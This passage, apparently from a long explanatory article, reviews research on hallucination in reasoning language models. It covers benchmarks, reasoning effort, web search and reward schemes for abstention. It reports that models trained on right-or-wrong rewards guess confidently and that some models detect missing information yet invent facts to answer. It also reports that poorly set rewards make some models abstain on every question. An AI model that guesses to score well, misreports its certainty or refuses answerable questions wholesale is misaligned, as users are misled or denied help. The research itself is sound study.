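Longer reasoning brought little benefit. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. Several models also gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. As a share of all SimpleQA questions, wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 24.5% without reasoning to 14.9% with a little, then rose to about 24% with a lot, which cancelled nearly all of the reduction shown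 in the table above. It still answered roughly twice as many questions correctly as it did without reasoning.

In other models, wrong answers on the same test fell instead, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

The increase and the decrease in wrong answers both come mainly from changes in the models' willingness to answer. When gpt-oss-20b gave a wrong answer at high effort but not at low effort, it had abstained at low effort in 95% of cases. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained instead in 93% of cases and gave the right answer in the rest. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the exact amount of a bail bond. With a budget of 256 tokens, it ran out of tokens while reasoning and replied that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it finished reasoning and confidently gave a wrong figure.

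Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why longer thinking adds so few right answers. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while thinking, and *R* its final answer. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) measures how much the final answer reveals about the correct one. Because the model writes *T* without any outside source, and *R* depends only on the question and *T*,

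*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*).

In words, the final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the trace does, and the trace can't contain more than the model does. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If the question has *m* equally likely answers, then

Pr(*R* ≠ *A* | *c*) ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*.

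A model asked for the birthday of a person who never appeared in its training data has no information to choose among 365 possible answers. Its chance of failing is at least 1 − log 2 / log 365, or about 88%, however long it reasons. The true figure is higher, since a blind guess succeeds once in 365 tries.

This argument counts an abstention as a failure, so it doesn't predict whether a model that lacks the answer will guess or abstain. It also gives a tight bound only when the model has little information about the answer. GPT-5's rise from 20% to 41% on SimpleQA suggests that a model can contain a fact that it fails to produce without reasoning. A modest amount of reasoning seems to be enough to recover most of these facts.

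Zhao and colleagues got better results by using the same computing power to draw 15 separate responses to each question and taking the most common answer. Accuracy again barely changed for most models, but wrong answers fell for all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the improvement again came from more abstentions, probably because wrong guesses vary, so no single one comes up as often as "I don't know".

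### Looking the answer up

Web search avoids the mathematical limit by bringing in information from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without the tool, it wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens with no gain in accuracy, and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

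In OpenAI's tests of long answers, browsing had an even larger effect on the models with the highest rates of false claims. The rates appear in two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. In biographies, browsing cut o3's rate from 24.2% to 5.7%, o4-mini's from 37.7% to 5.1% and gpt-5-thinking's from 3.7% to 1.0%. On questions about concepts, though, o3's rate fell only from 5.9% to 4.5%, so web access alone doesn't always reduce false claims by much.

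The chart of results without browsing also allows a rough comparison of models with and without long reasoning from the same generation. In biographies, gpt-5-main, which answers without long reasoning, got 6.9% of its claims wrong, nearly twice the rate of gpt-5-thinking. On the other two sets of questions, the models' error rates were within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

### Long conversations that require sources

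Most of these tests consist of single questions answered with a name or a number. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to professional use. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked follow-up questions, for three turns in all. Outside programming, the tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim.

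An AI judge then extracted the claims, searched for the cited sources and read them in full where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that the judge counted as hallucinations. For programming, it is the share of responses that used something nonexistent, such as a package or function.

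This standard is strict because a true statement fails if the cited source doesn't support it. The rates are therefore far higher than on OpenAI's tests and not comparable with them. Averaged over the four fields, GPT-5's rate was 71.8% without reasoning and 64.8% with it. The newer GPT-5.2's rate fell from 58.8% to 53.8% with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose slightly, from 75.8% to 76.8%, mostly because of its programming results.

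More reasoning effort had no consistent effect here either. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

Web search helped more than reasoning did. It cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. It mainly reduced invented references. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with content that the judge could not find in the cited source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this unsupported content to PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. In some fields, search did not lower the rate. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions went from 33.5%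 to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rate in programming went from 25.7% to 29.0%.

The judge makes mistakes too, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence. On a sample of about 120 claims, its verdicts on content matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors of that size can't explain why Opus 4.5's rate halved.

Hallucinations became more common in later turns wherever the models had to cite sources. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, hallucinations became less common over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

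Fan and colleagues also ran a short test of when models abstain, asking about obscure but real artworks and research papers and about invented ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but guessed about the obscure ones. A likely explanation is that the training data contains enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess, but too little for the guess to be correct. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often and DeepSeek's model abstain less often. Zhao and colleagues also found that reasoning can make a model answer more or less often.

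### Where models stood in late 2026

Results on AA-Omniscience have changed a lot since the tests on GPT-5 and its contemporaries. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort tied for the best accuracy, at 39%. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 81% (its hallucination rate), so about half of all its responses were wrong. Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

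By mid-2026 the leading models answered far more questions correctly. An Artificial Analysis page that predates the revised question set lists Claude Fable 5 with 65% accuracy and a net score of 43. These figures imply that it got about 22% of all questions wrong, less than half of GPT-5's share. Wrong answers still made up about 63% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. When Fable 5 was released in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its record score to accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate, and noted that the older Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the questions in place of Fable 5.

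A new model can have a higher net score than its predecessor and still hallucinate more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's. But it answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. Removing questions that nearly every model answers correctly lowers accuracy, but it should hardly change the hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers. The company has published a sample of the questions, which developers could train on, but across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

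On the new set, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Argon ran at its high reasoning setting, so a model can reason at length and still rarely guess. However, a model can also get a low rate by answering hardly any questions. On the old questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Argon can answer many more questions correctly than MiniCPM5-1B, but its accuracy is at most about 48%, because it is not among the top three on the net score, where third place is 46.

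Gemini 4 Carbon, a related Google model, has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, got 68% right and about 22% wrong. That is about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

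## Why training on checkable answers encourages guessing

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting a hard problem right. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a right answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0. If the model answers, it earns 0.05 on average. If it writes "I don't know", it earns nothing. When the chance of being right is *q*,

expected reward for answering = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*,

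while abstaining always earns 0. Answering is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever *q* is above zero.

The argument comes from Kalai and colleagues, who prove it for any test that scores each answer 0 or 1 and scores abstentions 0. They call the proof trivial, but the result applies to most of the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, an AI judge scores responses from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

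The same arithmetic applies to training rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a method in which each response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. Suppose that of 16 responses to a problem, one is a lucky guess that is correct, ten are wrong and five are abstentions. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +3.87 and each of the other 15 gets about −0.26, so training discourages the abstentions exactly as much as the wrong answers. If none of the 16 is correct, every advantage is zero, so the abstentions still gain nothing.

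### Putting a price on wrong answers

The incentive changes if wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. Then

expected reward for answering = *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the confidence above which answering pays. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. With *t* = 0.5 the cost is 1 point, and the same model should answer, because it would earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With *t* = 0 there is no penalty, and guessing always pays. (The paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two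 thirds.)

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the mainstream benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. Without a stated threshold, models that abstain often and models that rarely abstain can each score best under some penalty, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. Stating the threshold could in principle allow a single model to score best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers.

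### Errors that start in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues have a second result, which concerns pretraining and involves no rewards at all. It compares producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. In the simplest version of the result,

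error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is how often the classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid and false statements. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier can't work out one that is missing from its training data. This leads to a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

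This result explains where a model's false answers come from, and the scoring argument explains why the model gives them instead of abstaining. The two problems need different remedies, because penalizing wrong answers can't teach a model a birthday that was missing from its training text, and adding more text doesn't change a test that gives zero points for "I don't know".

### Training with and without unanswerable problems

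If the scoring argument is right, standard training will make a model abstain less. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They needed problems on which abstaining was certainly correct, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable. For example, a problem about the 1,000-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers", which doesn't give enough information to calculate an answer. Two of them checked 300 altered problems by hand and found that about 87% were properly unanswerable. The test used only problems that people had verified. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

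Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, before standard training and on 8% afterward. Across four models and three test sets, abstention after standard training was at most 9% in eleven of the twelve cases and 16% in the other. Even before training, the models' average abstention rates were only between 0 and about 20%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Their reward function works in three steps:

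1. Give the response a code *c*, which is 1 if it matches the known answer, −1 if it is "I don't know", and 0 if it is anything else.
2. Give the problem a code *k*, which is 1 if it is answerable and −1 if it is not.
3. Multiply the two. The reward is 1 if the product is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A right answer to an answerable problem earns 1 (1 × 1), and so does an abstention on an unanswerable one ((−1) × (−1)). For an abstention on an answerable problem, the product is −1 and the model earns nothing, just as it would for a wrong answer. In standard training every problem is answerable, so "I don't know" can never earn a reward.

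Once some problems are unanswerable, abstaining is rewarded only when the problem is flawed. If the chance of a flaw is *u*, abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*) × *q*, where *q* is now the chance of solving the problem if it is sound. A model that knew only that 10% of problems were flawed should therefore abstain whenever *q* is below about 11%. So this reward also encourages some caution on sound problems that are too hard for the model, even though abstaining on those earns nothing.

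The table compares standard training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The first three rows show how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions, and the last three show its accuracy on answerable ones. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (mathematics), abstained | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
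| Altered competition problems, abstained | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| SelfAware (factual), abstained | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), accuracy | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics), accuracy | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| AMC23 (competition), accuracy | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the four models changed a lot. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2 points on GSM8K and 8 on AMC23, though 8 points on AMC23 is only about three of its 40 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed at this share of unanswerable training problems, but its abstention rate reached roughly 90% when the share was 30%. Larger shares reduced accuracy more. With half the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average math accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

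The SelfAware figures are the most striking because the models trained only on mathematics, while SelfAware contains factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the SelfAware questions they used were all unanswerable, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 100%. They measured accuracy only in mathematics. The results therefore can't show whether Qwen2.5-7B had also stopped answering factual questions whose answers it knew.

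### Abstention on a wider range of questions

Questions can also be unanswerable for reasons other than a missing number. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false premise, some concern matters of opinion, and some leave out an essential detail. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. They tested 20 models and used an AI judge to decide whether each response abstained. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

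The best-known result in AbstentionBench is that training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, including in mathematics and science. The figure comes from only two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, each compared with the ordinary model it was built from. Both were trained by distillation, with no reinforcement learning of their own. The result is therefore good evidence that learning to reason at length can reduce abstention, but only indirect evidence about the effect of rewards.

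In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the versions of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers had released from each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved while the model was imitating good responses and learning from preferences, then got worse in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On questions that lack essential context, however, the sharpest drop came in the imitation stage, so these rewards aren't the only cause of worse abstention.

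In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on newer open models. They tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions from six model families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and warned each reasoning model that the task might lack information. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, while the non-reasoning versions were on average better at abstaining. All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in an accompanying study, though the people had an easier task because they chose between two buttons, one labelled "Not definitively answerable".

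The leading models of late 2026 are much larger than any of these, and some, such as Gemini 4 Argon, rarely guess on AA-Omniscience.

### Models that detect the flaw and answer anyway

A model can fail to abstain even when it has detected that information is missing. In the traces that Tsvilodub and colleagues annotated, the models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of the trace, but they kept reasoning, often for longer than on answerable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that traces contained expressions of doubt that were absent from the final answers.

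Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined the internal activity of five small reasoning models as they worked on 1,000 of the altered problems from Shi and colleagues. The models abstained too rarely, and they failed in two ways. Some responses invented the missing information. When asked how much a buyer would save by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement, one model made up a $9.99 handling charge and used it to reach an answer. In other responses, the model kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

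Liu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the problem was answerable. By the end of the trace, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. This shows the information is present in the model, though not that the model uses it when choosing a response. They also interrupted the traces and asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but this is weaker evidence because the request itself reveals that there is a flaw.

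To test whether the signal can improve behaviour, Liu and colleagues monitored the reasoning with a probe and prompted the model to abstain when the signal was strong enough. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by only 1 point. For Qwen3-14B, abstention rose from 54% to 78% and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. So a good part of the failure in these models is that they detect a flaw but don't act on it, as one would expect from training that never rewards abstention.

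### Reasoning or scoring?

The derivation applies to any model trained or selected with a score that gives no credit for abstaining, whether or not the model reasons. Kalai and colleagues point out that this includes models with web search when the search fails to find an answer.

Several experiments support this reading. *KARL* (2026) trained models on short factual questions instead of mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Their accuracy rose, but they stopped abstaining. Tülu 3 abstained less once its training rewarded right answers, even though it does not write long reasoning traces. When Shi and colleagues changed only a tenth of the training problems, leaving the models free to reason as before, most of the guessing on their tests went away.

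Ordinary models also answer when they have internal signs that they shouldn't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they wrote the first token of a response. It compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the network that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The study shows that models can answer despite these signs without a long reasoning trace, but it doesn't rule out scoring as the cause, because some of these models may have been rewarded for right answers during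 training.

Reasoning itself may also encourage guessing. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained less often on unanswerable word problems. The model was the same at both lengths, so a difference in training rewards can't explain the change. One plausible explanation is that a longer trace gives the model more chances to produce something that looks like an answer. However, their results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed, and Zhao and colleagues found that some models abstain more when they reason.

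The evidence overall suggests that scoring alone can make models guess, and that long reasoning can make some models guess more. o3 abstained less often than o1 on PersonQA, which fits this account but can't confirm it, because OpenAI has not described how the two models' rewards differed.

### Rewarding abstention

If the scoring encourages guessing, the obvious remedy is to change the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*λ* for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). It suggests *λ* = 1 for homework help (a threshold of 50%) and *λ* = 100 for medical diagnosis (99%). Setting *λ* to 0 restores the standard reward, under which the model always answers.

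In practice, models often don't learn to switch from abstaining to answering at the confidence threshold. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for abstaining. With the abstention reward at 0.3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 65% confidence. At that setting, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. It lost almost one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided. The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question. The test had only about 100 questions, but these changes are too large to be due to chance.

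*KARL* found that fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often drive models to abstain on everything. It traced the problem to questions on which every sampled response is either wrong or an abstention. Training then reinforces the abstentions, because they always receive the higher reward. Such questions are common early in training, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. Jha and colleagues found the opposite failure on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never abstained before reinforcement learning, so there were no abstentions to reinforce, and reinforcement learning alone left its abstention rate at zero.

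Two other schemes vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) gives +1 for abstaining when all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. The break-even point is still a 50% chance of being right, as with fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, but the model loses more by answering below that point or abstaining above it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search the web, also gives a higher reward for abstaining on questions that the model usually fails, and adds a penalty intended to stop the model from abstaining on almost every question.

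Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a mathematical reason for the collapse. Standard training maximises the expected reward, and the size of each update shrinks as the model comes to produce one outcome almost every time. A model that nearly always abstains therefore gets almost no push back towards solving problems. They maximise a different quantity,

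(1 − *c*) log *P*(right) + *c* log(1 − *P*(wrong)),

where *c* is between 0 and 1 and sets the degree of caution. As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, the first logarithm falls without limit, so the push towards solving problems never fades.

They trained one 4-billion-parameter model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On AIME, a hard high-school math competition, switching from the least cautious instruction to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model never abstained under the least cautious instruction, then under the most cautious one it answered about a quarter of the problems and got two thirds of those right. This is a far better trade-off than Jha and colleagues obtained, partly because the model got most problems wrong to begin with,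 so most of the answers it could withhold were wrong.

Arora and colleagues rewarded a model playing Minesweeper for avoiding mines even if it didn't finish the board. It won 77.4% of games, up from 67.4%, and hit mines in 6.0%, down from 17.0%. Without that reward, the model took more risks towards the end of a game, when playing safe no longer earned anything. The mathematics training also improved results on AbstentionBench to some extent. The combined score for abstaining when appropriate and answering otherwise rose from 0.47 under a fairly bold instruction to 0.68 under the most cautious one, compared with 0.59 for a standard model of the same size.

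He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model on the exact penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold in the prompt. An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved the same at every threshold. They traced the failure to dividing by the standard deviation when calculating advantages, which cancels the size of the penalty. In a group with 4 right and 12 wrong answers, the right answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. Without the division, the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5 for the small penalty and +7.5 and −2.5 for the large one, so the model can learn the difference. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where huge penalties would otherwise have dominated the training.

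As the threshold set in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still below the 90% threshold, so the model was answering some questions it should have skipped. The extra abstentions also reduced right answers from roughly 55% to 41% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10%.

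### Extending the reward to prose

All these rewards need a checker, or at least a label that marks a problem as unanswerable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) extended such rewards to ordinary prose. During training, a second language model compared each response with web pages collected in advance. The response earned 1 if nothing in it contradicted those pages and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned as much as a fully correct answer.

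According to the derivation, a model trained this way should always abstain, because an answer can never earn more than an abstention and may earn less. A second term in the training prevents this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model produced short, uninformative responses.

With a suitable penalty, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on two short-answer tests fell from an average of 60.6% to 27.6% of all questions, while its right answers fell by less than 15% in relative terms. When it had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost any knowledge. Its scores in mathematics and programming also held up. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

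This reward depends on having documents that contradict a false statement. A biography of a well-known person can be checked against many web pages. But if a model explains a new experiment's result, probably no existing page contradicts the explanation, so an unsupported explanation would earn the full reward.

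## How errors survive and grow in long reasoning

Reasoning models often check their work before they answer, as R1-Zero did when it stopped halfway through an equation and started again. These checks help more with some kinds of mistakes than with others.

### Rechecking a sum and rechecking a fact

A model can check a calculation by redoing it a different way. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of errors in reasoning models, describes a trace in which a model gave 29 as the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33. The model could have caught the mistake by multiplying 33 by 31, which gives 1,023 and leaves a remainder of 1. Instead, it got three more remainders wrong and used the wrong values in later products. Its final answer agreed with its trace, so checking only that the two matched would not have revealed the errors.

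A model has no such second way to reach a forgotten fact. If it has learned the wrong year for a battle, a second attempt at recall will probably produce the same wrong year, and the agreement will look like confirmation. If it has learned no year at all, its attempts may differ, as when one model gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays for the same person. The disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which year is right.

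A model's ability to catch its own errors matters more as traces get longer. Suppose each step independently has a 1% chance of introducing an error. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the model's checks catch 90% of errors, the chance that at least one survives is about 10%. If they catch only 10%, it is about 60%. Real steps are not independent, and a longer trace gives a model more chances to correct itself. Yu and colleagues rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate in real traces as limited or mixed.

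Models may rarely change their answers when they check their own reasoning. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes research in which reflection mostly confirmed the answer a model had already reached. Training on traces that contained reflection did help, but by making the first answer right more often.

### When reasoning recovers a fact

A second attempt at recall can sometimes help, because a model may have stored a fact that it can't produce on demand. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it, without reasoning, after reading the original passage up to where the fact appeared. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the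 Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly 26% to 34% of them without reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. The gap between storing and knowing is partly due to the definitions, because a model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. Still, reasoning clearly helps much more when the model has stored the fact.

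Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. The words in the trace also matter. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but answered correctly when it first listed the other kings. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers supplied the facts from its trace without the answer.

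This kind of recall is risky because the model may make up the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues drew 100 traces per question and had a model with web search check the facts in them. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of traces with only true facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On simpler questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate with true ones. The fitted line had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference. This slope may exaggerate the difference, because some of the rates came from as few as ten traces, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens such a line even if false facts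 do no harm. Yu and colleagues also point out that nobody inserted the false facts. A model that was unsure from the start might produce a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

A model may state a false fact in a trace even when it knows the true one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two small Qwen3 models. When an answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, rewrote that step as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model answered the separate question correctly. They conclude that the earlier reasoning had misled it. Luck may explain part of this, because a model that recalls a fact correctly most of the time can get it wrong in the trace and right on a second try. A fairer test would also repeat the step with the earlier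 reasoning in place.

### Repeated flaws and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions depended on how developers had trained a model. They also looked for two faults in the reasoning traces behind wrong answers. One is flaw repetition, in which the model tries again in new words but keeps the same mistaken idea. For example, when asked what a character says in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero kept rewording a false quotation about fear and never gave an answer.

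In think-answer mismatch, the final answer departs from the trace. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace, with some doubt, and then answered Fred Hager. (The paper marks Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names were wrong.)

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in which an AI judge found the two faults, for one model from each training route.

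| Training | Model | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | DeepMath-Zero | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Flaw repetition was roughly two to three times as common in DeepMath-Zero and the distilled model as in GLM-4-Z1-32B. Mismatch was clearly more common only in DeepMath-Zero. With one model per route, though, the training may not be the reason. GLM-4-Z1-32B is more than four times the size of the other two, if the table names the right distilled model. (The paper's text names the 32-billion-parameter version instead.)

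Only a minority of the wrong answers came from traces that went in circles or contradicted the answer. More than three quarters of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers showed neither fault, as did about 93% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. For most wrong answers, a reader therefore lacks two of the more obvious warning signs.

### Signs of uncertainty

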